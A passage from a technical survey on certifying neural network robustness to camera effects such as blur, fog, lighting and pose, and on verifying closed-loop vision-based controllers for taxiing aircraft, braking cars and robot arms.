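Defocus also depends on distance. If a lens with an opening 5 mm wide is focused on the far distance, a point 10 metres away becomes a disc half a pixel wide at the same focal length, and a point 1 metre away becomes a disc 5 pixels wide. The Gaussian certificates on ImageNet reach a width of 6 pixels, which is wide enough for these examples. However, they apply the same blur to every object, and a Gaussian has soft edges, unlike a disc.

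Real blur and software blur also differ around bright lights at night. A lens blurs the light before the sensor clips it to its maximum value, whereas software usually blurs stored values that are already clipped. If a headlamp 20 times brighter than the sensor's maximum is smeared evenly over ten pixels, each pixel still receives twice the maximum, and the photo shows a solid white streak. Software that starts from the clipped image spreads a stored value of 1 over the ten pixels, so each gets only 0.1 and the streak is faint.

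A verifier could account for depth by using a separate blur kernel for each region, if the depths are known. The scene models used for camera movement include depths, but they also introduce errors.

### Fog, rain and snow

In real fog, the haze density of a pixel depends on the distance Z to the object in it:

ε = 1 − exp(−3Z/V),

where V is the visibility, the distance at which only 5% of the light gets through. With a visibility of 100 metres, the density is 0.26 for an object 10 metres away, 0.78 at 50 metres and almost 1 at 200 metres. Paterson and colleagues gave the whole picture one density. For a street scene that is wrong, but their speed-limit signs are cropped so closely that everything in the picture is about equally far away, and there the uniform model has nearly the right form.

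This lets us convert one of their certificates into a distance. A sign network tolerated haze up to a density of 0.525 on one image, which this fog reaches at 25 metres. That conversion assumes pixel values are proportional to light intensity. With white haze and the camera's usual compression of brightness values, a black numeral reaches a stored value of 0.525 at a true density of only 0.24, which occurs at 9 metres. Accounting for the camera's encoding therefore reduces the certificate's practical range to about a third, although the proof itself is unchanged.

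Fog also surrounds lamps with a glow, which the haze formula omits. Rain leaves drops on the windscreen that bend the view behind them, and it wets the road, which then reflects headlights. Snow hides lane markings. The deterministic certificates for haze and blur cover none of these effects.

### Certified networks on corruption benchmarks

A network trained for certification might handle real weather better than an ordinary one, even if that weather lies outside the certified set. Li and colleagues tested this in 2021 on CIFAR-10-C and ImageNet-C, two benchmarks in which software applies fog, snow, several blurs and other corruptions to standard test images. They used 19 corruptions at the highest of five strengths, with 500 images for each.

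The network under test had a certificate against combined Gaussian blur, translation, brightness and contrast. They compared it with an ordinary network and with AugMix, a training method that mixes randomly altered copies of each image and provides no certificate. These are some of the accuracies:

| Corruption | CIFAR-10-C: TSS | CIFAR-10-C: ordinary | CIFAR-10-C: AugMix | ImageNet-C: TSS | ImageNet-C: ordinary | ImageNet-C: AugMix |
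|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fog | 62.0% | 63.4% | 65.4% | 18.0% | 24.0% | 22.2% |
| Snow | 69.4% | 68.2% | 75.6% | 13.8% | 16.0% | 22.6% |
| Motion blur | 70.2% | 54.8% | 68.6% | 11.4% | 14.2% | 25.2% |
| Gaussian blur | 75.8% | 34.6% | 67.4% | 33.0% | 11.2% | 15.2% |
| Brightness | 71.8% | 82.4% | 82.4% | 35.8% | 56.8% | 56.6% |
| Pixelation | 76.0% | 42.0% | 59.0% | 55.6% | 19.6% | 39.2% |
| Average of all 19 | 67.4% | 53.9% | 65.5% | 21.9% | 18.3% | 25.7% |

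On CIFAR-10-C, the TSS network had the highest average accuracy. On ImageNet-C, it beat the ordinary network by an average of 3.6 percentage points, but leaving out pixelation would halve that lead. It did worse than the ordinary network on 8 of the 19 corruptions, including snow, fog and motion blur. With 500 images, gaps of two or three points can arise by chance, but the gap for fog is six points.

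The brightness result is the most surprising, because brightness was one of the changes the network was trained for. The loss of clean accuracy that comes with smoothing over blur is a likelier cause than the one Li and colleagues suggest, which is that the altered images are too extreme even for people. Their explanation cannot account for why the ordinary network classified 56.8% of the same images correctly.

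These tests provide evidence, but not proof, of how the network handles corruptions that the certificate does not cover. Each image shows only one fog pattern, and the network could fail on another pattern of the same strength. The fog is also simulated, not photographed. The network had already trained on four of the 19 corruptions.

Networks can also rank differently on corruption accuracy and certified accuracy. AugMix had the best average on ImageNet-C, but when Li and colleagues smoothed it, they could not certify any images against the four combined changes, compared with 32.8% for TSS. The AugMix network had never learned to classify the random copies used in the vote, so the zero result is due more to a poor fit with smoothing than to a lack of robustness.

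### Are the certified sets too artificial to matter?

A sceptic could conclude that uniform shifts, single kernels and flat scenes are too unlike what real cameras record for proofs about them to be useful. Training for them may even do harm, as the results in the brightness row suggest.

Certificates for ℓp balls have faced the same objection. In *Is Certifying ℓp Robustness Still Worthwhile?*, Mangal, Leino and colleagues (2023) argue that certification has practical value because resistance to ℓp-bounded changes is a minimal requirement for using a model safely where security is critical. They also point to growing evidence that robustness around individual inputs may have benefits beyond security.

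The argument about a minimal requirement also applies well to parametric changes. If a network misreads a stop sign after a simulated 1-degree rotation, and a person still reads it easily, the network has a defect, however crude the simulation. Passing the same check shows only that this defect is absent. The hoped-for wider benefits have weaker support here, because TSS training helped against most blurs on CIFAR-10-C but not against fog.

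Parametric ranges also have a practical advantage over ℓp distances because instruments can measure many of the parameters. A tilt sensor can detect when a camera has left its certified range of angles, and a visibility sensor can do the same for haze. No instrument on a car measures the ℓ2 distance between the camera's image and the one it would have taken on a clear day.

### What aviation guidance asks for

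The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) certifies aircraft, in the legal sense of approving them, and is extending its rules to machine learning. In a paper for a September 2026 conference of civil aviation authorities, EASA (2026) suggests that regulators ask applicants what the boundaries of the intended operational domain are and whether the evidence covers normal, abnormal and edge-case conditions. It also suggests asking how applicants verified that the model generalizes and is robust, and how they will detect drifting data in service. The paper lists robustness testing among the expected activities but does not mention formal proofs or set limits for angles, blur or fog.

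Stefani (2026) reads EASA's current guidance as requiring applicants to show that their operational design domain (the set of conditions the system must handle) is complete and that they have verified the system across all of it. Werner (2026), in *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation*, finds that EASA gives only limited guidance on how to turn assumptions about operation into requirements for the network.

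A robustness certificate could supply part of the evidence, for example by showing that a runway detector gives the right answer on a set of test images for every camera pitch between −1 and 1 degree. Only measurements on aircraft can show whether 1 degree is the right limit and whether the list of conditions is complete.

The rules are unfinished. EASA proposed its first detailed specifications in November 2025. According to AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*, comments closed in March 2026 and EASA had not yet responded to them in September. In June, EASA (2026) also invited comments on a new issue of its guidance, which adds reinforcement learning and systems that may operate with no human present.

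### Certified ranges beside real ones

The table compares prominent certificates for each kind of change with the size of that change in practice. In the last column, only the lighting entry comes from recorded changes. The work on these certificates lacks measured field ranges, so the pose entries are the limits assumed in the 2026 robot experiments and the pitch of the braking car, and the remaining entries are the calculated examples above.

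| Change | Certified range and share of images | Guarantee | Size in practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness shift | up to 0.4, 70.0% on ImageNet (Li and colleagues, 2021) | high confidence, for the vote, without clipping | 1% stray light adds 0.12 to black, 0.01 to mid-grey |
| Exposure, as contrast | factor 0.6 to 1.4 with brightness up to 0.4, 61.4% on ImageNet (Li and colleagues, 2021) | high confidence, for the vote, without clipping | factor 1.37 per stop, 3.5 at the tunnel exit |
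| Gamma | exponent 1 to 2, 66% on ImageNet (Korzh and colleagues, 2023) | numerical estimate, for the vote | exponent 2.2 for uncompressed light |
| Shadows and moving lights | half of the recorded changes, 12.4% of pixels (Wong and Kolter, 2020) | high confidence, for generated images | 25 recorded lighting conditions per scene |
| Roll | up to 30 degrees, 30.4% on ImageNet (Li and colleagues, 2021) | high confidence, for the vote | 1 degree, assumed |
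| Yaw | 0 to 2.5 degrees, 42% on CIFAR-10 (Durand and colleagues, 2026) | deterministic, with an invented border | 1 degree, assumed |
| Pitch | 0 to 5 degrees, 10% on CIFAR-10 (Durand and colleagues, 2026) | deterministic, with an invented border | 1.3 degrees for the braking car |
| Camera shift | up to 10 cm forwards or backwards, 81.7% on MetaRoom (Hu and colleagues, 2022) | high confidence, for a recorded scene | 1 mm, assumed |
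| Motion blur | 9-pixel kernel at 90 degrees, 36 of 45 MNIST cases (Brückner and Lomuscio, 2025) | deterministic, one kernel per picture | 1 to 10 pixels within one picture |
| Defocus, as Gaussian blur | width up to 6 pixels, 51.6% on ImageNet (Li and colleagues, 2021) | high confidence, for the vote | 0.5 to 5 pixels within one picture |
| Fog | density up to 0.623 on one sign image (Paterson and colleagues, 2021) | deterministic, uniform density | 0.26 at 10 metres, 0.78 at 50 metres |
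| Snow and other corruptions | 0% at the radius holding three quarters of the corrupted images (Wong and Kolter, 2020) | high confidence, for generated images | no single parameter |

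## From certified images to the behaviour of an agent

A classifier's certificate covers one answer on one image. A network that steers a car or moves a robot arm operates in a closed loop, producing a new output many times a second, and each output moves the agent and so changes the next image. These outputs are usually continuous, so a certificate has to bound how far an action can change, as the certified steering bounds of Yang and colleagues do. Even a tight bound may not be enough, because an error too small to matter in one frame can recur in the next and gradually carry the agent off course.

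### A tilted camera on a runway

Katz, Corso and colleagues (2021), in *Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models*, studied a controller that keeps a taxiing aircraft near the centre line of a runway. From a picture taken by a camera on the wing, a network estimates the aircraft's distance p from the centre line in metres and its heading error θ in degrees. The steering angle is then

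φ = −0.74 × p − 0.44 × θ.

Suppose the camera mount has turned slightly, so that the heading estimate is always 1 degree too high while the estimate of p remains correct. The aircraft stops drifting sideways only when it points straight down the runway and the steering angle is zero. This requires −0.74 × p − 0.44 = 0, so the aircraft settles 0.59 metres to one side of the centre line.

If the heading estimate were instead 1 degree too high or too low at random, with a new draw at each one-second steering update, most of the errors would cancel, and the typical distance from the centre line would be about 0.17 metres. The persistent error is the same size but leads to a distance more than three times as large.

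The offset also changes every later image. A constant error of 5 degrees would move the aircraft almost 3 metres to one side, and a test set recorded close to the centre line contains no images from that position. Certificates for those test images would not cover the images that the tilted camera delivers.

### One error in a thousand frames

Suppose a network has a 0.1% chance of a dangerous error in each frame, and a drive lasts 1,000 frames, about half a minute of video. By the union bound, the chance of at least one error is at most the sum of the chances for each frame. Here the sum is 1,000 × 0.1% = 100%, so the bound gives no guarantee. To keep the sum to at most 1%, the chance per frame has to be at most 0.001%.

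The union bound is conservative because it holds however the errors are related. If they were independent, the chance of at least one error would be 1 − 0.999^1000, or 63%. If the camera angle alone determined whether the network fails, and the angle never changed, the chance would be 0.1%, but an error in one frame would mean an error in all 1,000.

Reaching 0.001% is much easier in randomized smoothing, where the uncertainty comes from the noisy copies drawn for certification, than when a failure rate is estimated from random tests. With 1,000 copies that all agree, lowering the allowed error from 0.1% to 0.001% reduces the largest certifiable radius only from 2.46σ to about 2.28σ. With random tests, showing with 99.9% confidence that the failure rate is below 0.1% takes about 6,900 tests without a failure, and showing that it is below 0.001% takes about 690,000.

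Deterministic certificates have no failure probabilities to add up across frames, so a proof for each of 1,000 frames is a proof for all of them. But a verifier that treats every frame separately also allows the camera to tilt one way in one frame and the other way in the next, which can make a true claim impossible to prove.

For example, suppose a car estimates its distance to an obstacle as 50 metres and, 0.1 seconds later, as 49 metres, which gives a closing speed of 10 metres per second. If a tilted camera adds the same error, between −0.5 and 0.5 metres, to both estimates, the error cancels in the difference and the speed is still exactly 10 metres per second. If the error could differ between the two frames within that range, the difference could be anything from 0 to 2 metres and the speed anything from 0 to 20 metres per second. A real tilt causes a larger error at longer distances,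 so the errors would mostly but not completely cancel.

One parameter range shared by all frames therefore gives tighter bounds than a separate range for each. Sharing the parameter also helps with statistical guarantees, because an engineer can draw one camera angle per drive, simulate the whole drive and record whether it fails. If all 459 simulated drives succeed, the failure rate per drive is below 1% with 99% confidence, regardless of how many frames each drive has. This guarantee applies only to drives that resemble the simulated ones. If the camera mount also vibrates, the model needs a second, smaller parameter that can change from frame to frame.

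### What a planner can conclude from a certified detector

In many vehicles the network only detects objects, and a separate planner decides how to drive. *COMMIT* (2024) certifies detectors that combine a camera with a laser scanner (lidar) against rotation and shifts of the detected object. For a certified scene, a planner could rely on the detector to still find a car if the car were turned slightly or a little farther away.

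To turn such a guarantee into a safe distance, the planner also needs a limit on how wrong the detected box can be. The usual measure of the box's accuracy is the volume that the detected and true boxes share, divided by the volume they cover together. If a certificate guarantees a value of at least 0.5 for a car 4.5 metres long, the detected box could still leave out the nearest 2.25 metres, so the planner would have to stop the vehicle that much earlier.

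The guarantee also stops applying quickly when objects move. If a certificate covers shifts of up to 1 metre and the other car approaches at 10 metres per second, the car leaves the certified range after 0.1 seconds. The planner then needs a certificate for a new scene, in which the background and the other vehicles have also changed. None of these certificates covers the planner's decisions.

### A robot arm with a shifted camera

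A visuomotor policy is a network that turns camera images directly into movements. In *Probabilistic Reachable-Action Verification of Visuomotor Policies via Set-Based Training*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues measured how much a small shift of a fixed camera changes the commands to a simulated robot arm. They used LIBERO-10, a benchmark of ten household tasks, and focused on one in which the arm puts a black bowl in a drawer and closes it.

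Each image passes through ResNet18, a standard image encoder with frozen weights. The images from two cameras, one fixed and one on the wrist, together give 1,024 features, which a linear layer compresses to 32 numbers. A small policy network combines these numbers with the arm's position and the task, and returns the next ten commands. Each command has six continuous coordinates for movement and rotation, plus one for the gripper.

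Propagating bounds through the image encoder would have made them too loose to be useful, so Huang and colleagues started from the 32 numbers it outputs. They shifted the fixed camera by up to 1 degree and 1 mm per axis and recorded the largest change in any of the numbers. In 95% of the recorded states, this change was at most 0.240. The input set for training is therefore a box that extends 0.240 in each direction around the 32 numbers for the unshifted camera.

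They propagated this box through the policy as a zonotope, which describes each value as a centre plus a weighted sum of unknowns between −1 and 1. Neurons share these unknowns, so errors can cancel, as they do with linear bounds. If the input z of a ReLU lies between −1 and 3, the zonotope encloses the output as 0.75z + 0.375, plus or minus 0.375. Every ReLU whose input can have either sign adds one new unknown to represent this plus-or-minus term.

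The training loss combines the usual imitation error with a penalty on the width of the output zonotope. The penalty applies only while the zonotope is wider than a chosen target, and its weight grows during that time. Training changes only the policy, because changing the encoder or the compression layer would invalidate the calibrated box.

### The radius and the probability behind it

After training, Huang and colleagues measured the effect of camera shifts by sampling. They took 200 starting arrangements of the scene and drew one camera pose for each, uniformly within the limits. For each arrangement, they compared the commands with and without the shift at 16 stored states and kept the largest difference in any continuous coordinate. For conformal calibration, they sorted the 200 differences in ascending order and used number ⌈201 × 0.99⌉ = 199, the second largest, as the radius.

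The table gives the 2026 radii for three training runs, in the same units as the commands. All four methods started from the same network and used the same camera poses within each run.

| Training | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 | Median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 0.231 | 0.181 | 0.191 | 0.191 |
| Penalty for different commands under shifted views | 0.220 | 0.201 | 0.186 | 0.201 |
| Attacks within the box | 0.173 | 0.138 | 0.114 | 0.138 |
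| Penalty on the zonotope's width | 0.111 | 0.113 | 0.077 | 0.111 |

A small radius is not useful if the arm hardly moves, so Huang and colleagues also required a success rate of at least 85%, both with and without camera shifts. One policy trained with attacks, the one with a radius of 0.173, did not meet this requirement. On fresh episodes, the three policies trained on the zonotope's width completed the task in 86 to 88% of attempts with the camera in place and in 92 to 98% with a shifted camera. Each case had only 50 attempts, so the higher success with a shifted camera is probably due to chance.

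The results on all ten tasks are weaker. The new training passed the success test on three tasks, ordinary training with altered images passed on one of those three, and both failed on the other seven. On the task of putting soup and sauce in a basket, the radius fell from 0.132 to 0.048, but the success rate without camera shifts also fell, from 60% to 30%. On the bowl task, the new training gave a slightly larger radius (0.293 instead of 0.250) in this separate comparison, which used one run per method.

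For a new starting arrangement and camera pose drawn as in calibration, the probability is at least 99% that no continuous coordinate of the commands at the 16 states changes by more than the radius. The same pose applies to all 16 states, so no union bound over them is necessary. On 100 further arrangements, the radii covered 99 to 100% of cases.

The 99% is an average over possible calibrations as well as new cases. With 200 arrangements, about one calibration in eleven would give a radius that covers fewer than 98% of new cases.

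Up to 1% of cases may exceed the radius by any amount, so this is not a worst-case proof. The uniform draws also rarely include the most extreme poses. The chance that all six coordinates lie in the outer tenth of their ranges is one in a million, yet a badly fitted mount could stay in such a pose for months.

The stored states come from earlier runs with an unshifted camera, and the method compares two commands for the same state, changing only the camera. If a changed command moves the arm to a state that never occurred in those runs, the radius does not apply there. The success rates come from complete runs, in which errors can build up, but they are test results rather than certified guarantees.

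The zonotope gives a deterministic guarantee for every point in the box of 32 numbers, but camera shifts can move the numbers outside it. Depending on the training run, the numbers stayed inside the box at all 16 states for 76 to 100% of the test arrangements. A worst-case proof would need guaranteed bounds on the 32 numbers for every camera pose in the range. The zonotope was typically about 16 times as wide as the largest change that an attack found within the box. This factor was above 500 for the other three training methods, so the method used here made the policy much easier to verify.

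### Putting an image generator in the loop

To prove that an agent stays safe over a whole run, a verifier needs the possible images from every state the agent might reach. For the taxiing aircraft, Katz and colleagues trained a generator on 10,000 pictures from a flight simulator, shrunk to 8 by 16 grey pixels. The generator takes the distance p, the heading error θ and two latent numbers, which account for differences between pictures with the same p and θ, such as whether a dash of the centre line is in view.

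Connecting the generator's output to the controller's input produces a combined network with four inputs instead of 128 pixel values, so existing verifiers can handle it.

The method divides the states into 128 by 128 cells, each 17 cm wide and about half a degree high. For every cell, a verifier bounds the steering angle over all states in the cell and all values of the latent numbers. The equations of motion turn these bounds into a box of possible next states, and the method marks every cell that the box touches. Repeating these steps gives a set of cells that contains the reachable set, which is every state the aircraft can reach.

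Katz and colleagues proved that the aircraft stays on the runway from any starting position across its width, as long as its heading error is reasonably small. In the undecided cells, the aircraft is near an edge and heading outwards, and probably has no time to turn. For starting positions within 10 metres of the centre line and heading errors of up to 10 degrees, the reachable set shrank to a small region near the centre line within 16 seconds and stayed there.

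The proof covers only pictures that the generator can produce, so generator error limits it just as it limits certificates for learned weather. Katz and colleagues measured the gap between training pictures and generated ones by using the verifier to find the closest picture to each training picture that the generator could produce. They also cut off the outer fifth of each latent range because the generator often produced faulty pictures there, which makes the covered set smaller. The set also excludes pictures from a tilted camera, since all the training pictures came from a correctly mounted one.

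### A camera written as a network

In *NNLander-VeriF*, Santa Cruz and Shoukry (2022) avoided learned images by writing the camera as a ReLU network with weights set by hand. Their aircraft approaches a runway drawn as two straight lines. The camera returns a 16-by-16-pixel image in which a pixel is 1 if a line crosses it and 0 otherwise.

A ReLU network can't reproduce a pinhole camera exactly, because the camera formula divides by depth. Santa Cruz and Shoukry therefore describe the aircraft's state by where the ends of a runway line appear in the image. These coordinates already include the division, so the only remaining step is to test whether the line crosses the edges of each pixel.

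The test checks whether certain pairs of weighted sums have different signs. Two numbers a and b have the same sign exactly when |a + b| − |a| − |b| = 0, and |x| equals ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), so a few ReLUs can check each pair. The test uses 68 ReLUs per pixel per line, or 17,408 for the whole image.

The method divides the states into 4,096 small cubes and calculates how much the control signal may vary within a cube without violating the safety requirement. A network verifier then checks that the controller, connected to the camera network, stays within this limit.

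Santa Cruz and Shoukry reported that their controller passed, with the check taking an average of 76 seconds per cube, but the requirement was weak. The controller had to avoid one unsafe region for 20 steps, which is 2 seconds or 50 metres of flight. The control signal is the aircraft's pitch rate, which was allowed to vary by 1.1 radians per second, or 63 degrees per second. The camera model is exact for two white lines on a black background, but it doesn't include noise, clouds or other markings. Abstract rendering can handle far richer scenes, but Ji and colleagues applied it only in open loop, where the network's output doesn't move the camera.

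### Errors that grow with every step

*Scalable Surrogate Verification of Image-based Neural Network Control Systems* (Cai, Fan and Bak, 2024) identifies two reasons why reachable sets like those of Katz and colleagues are too large.

One source of imprecision is bounding the state and the action separately. Suppose a vehicle is x metres off course, with x between −1 and 1, and the controller moves it by −0.5x. The true offset after one step lies between −0.5 and 0.5. A verifier that uses only the separate ranges, −1 to 1 for the offset and −0.5 to 0.5 for the action, has to allow offsets from −1.5 to 1.5, so the error appears to grow even though the controller halves it.

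Cai and colleagues solve this by composition, adding the equations of motion to the network as a further layer so that the verifier bounds the next state directly. This failed at first for the taxiing aircraft, because the initial bounds on the steering angle went beyond 90 degrees, where the tangent in the equations becomes infinite. They then switched to an exact analysis of the network and approximated the equations by linear ones with a guaranteed bound on the error.

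The other error comes from rounding the reachable set to whole cells after every step, and it can grow large. In the second example, a car brakes automatically for an obstacle. The cells are 0.6 metres long and the controller acts 20 times a second. A car moving at up to 0.3 metres per second travels at most 1.5 cm in one step, but if it touches the next cell, the method counts that whole cell as reachable. After 100 steps, or 5 seconds, the reachable set has advanced 60 metres and reached the obstacle, while the real car would have moved at most 1.5 metres.

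Unrolling reduces this error by connecting several copies of the generator, controller and equations of motion in a row. The verifier then bounds two or three steps at once and rounds only at the end. On the taxiing problem, the final reachable set had 661 cells with the earlier method, 383 with composition, and 240 with composition and two unrolled steps.

On the braking problem, Cai and colleagues could not prove any of the 10,000 cells safe when they verified one step at a time. Unrolling three steps proved 2,669 cells safe but left 3,868 undecided, and longer chains took too long to verify. Limiting the controller to 10 actions a second reduced the undecided share from 38.7% to 7.4%, although the car braked slightly worse. The slower controller is easier to verify because the car moves farther in each step, so rounding adds relatively less error.

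### Deciding every cell

In September 2026, Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett used the same generator to decide all the remaining cells of the 20-hertz braking problem (*Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems*). The table shows the progress on the problem's 10,000 cells.

| Images and method | Proved safe | Crash found | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grey, one step (Cai and colleagues, 2024) | 0 | 3,463 | 6,537 |
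| Grey, two steps (Cai and colleagues, 2024) | 384 | 3,463 | 6,153 |
| Grey, three steps (Cai and colleagues, 2024) | 2,669 | 3,463 | 3,868 |
| Grey, combined methods (Akinwande and colleagues, 2026) | 6,536 | 3,464 | 0 |
| Colour, combined methods (Akinwande and colleagues, 2026) | 4,677 | 3,498 | 1,825 |

Most of the crashes are unavoidable, so counting them is a poor way to judge the network. Full braking slows the car by about 7.9 metres per second each second, so stopping from 30 metres per second takes 57 metres. At that braking rate, no controller could prevent a crash in about 32% of the grid, and simulation found crashes in 35% of cells.

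Of the 3,867 cells newly proved safe, 2,208 needed only a reachable set carried forward from the start. Tighter bounds and finer splitting settled another 551, unrolling settled 3, and working backwards from a crash settled the remaining 1,105. The backward method computes a set that contains every state from which a crash is still possible, and carries the reachable set forward for only part of the run. If the two sets don't overlap at that point, the car is safe. The whole analysis took 1,043 hours on a graphics processor, about 1,030 of them on the cells that Cai and colleagues had left undecided.

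For colour images, Akinwande and colleagues replaced the generator with a small network whose latent numbers represent physical quantities such as the lighting, so a range of latent numbers corresponds to a range of conditions that an engineer can understand. Its images also resembled unseen simulator frames more closely, with a structural similarity of 0.823 (1 means identical), compared with 0.489 for the earlier colour generator. When they reported the analysis, it had run for 550 hours, and 1,822 of the 1,825 undecided cells were still queued.

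These proofs apply to 32x32 pictures from a generator trained in a simulator, and no formal bound links those pictures to images from a real camera. The colour results use a simpler perception network than the original benchmark because verifiers still handle attention layers poorly. A 2025 method by Geng and colleagues also puts a learned image model in the loop, but it produces a single picture for each state, with no variation in lighting.

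Lighting was constant within each of the colour model's training runs, but the verifier allows it to change at every step. A proof of safety under changing lighting also holds under constant lighting. However, the verifier may fail to prove the safety of a cell that is safe under any constant lighting, and a crash found under changing lighting may be impossible under constant lighting.

One remedy is to treat the lighting or camera tilt as an extra state variable that stays constant during a run. Dividing its range into ten parts would turn the braking problem's 10,000 cells into 100,000. Verifying them all would take about 10,000 hours at the grey version's average time per cell, though each new cell would cover a narrower range of images and should be easier to verify.
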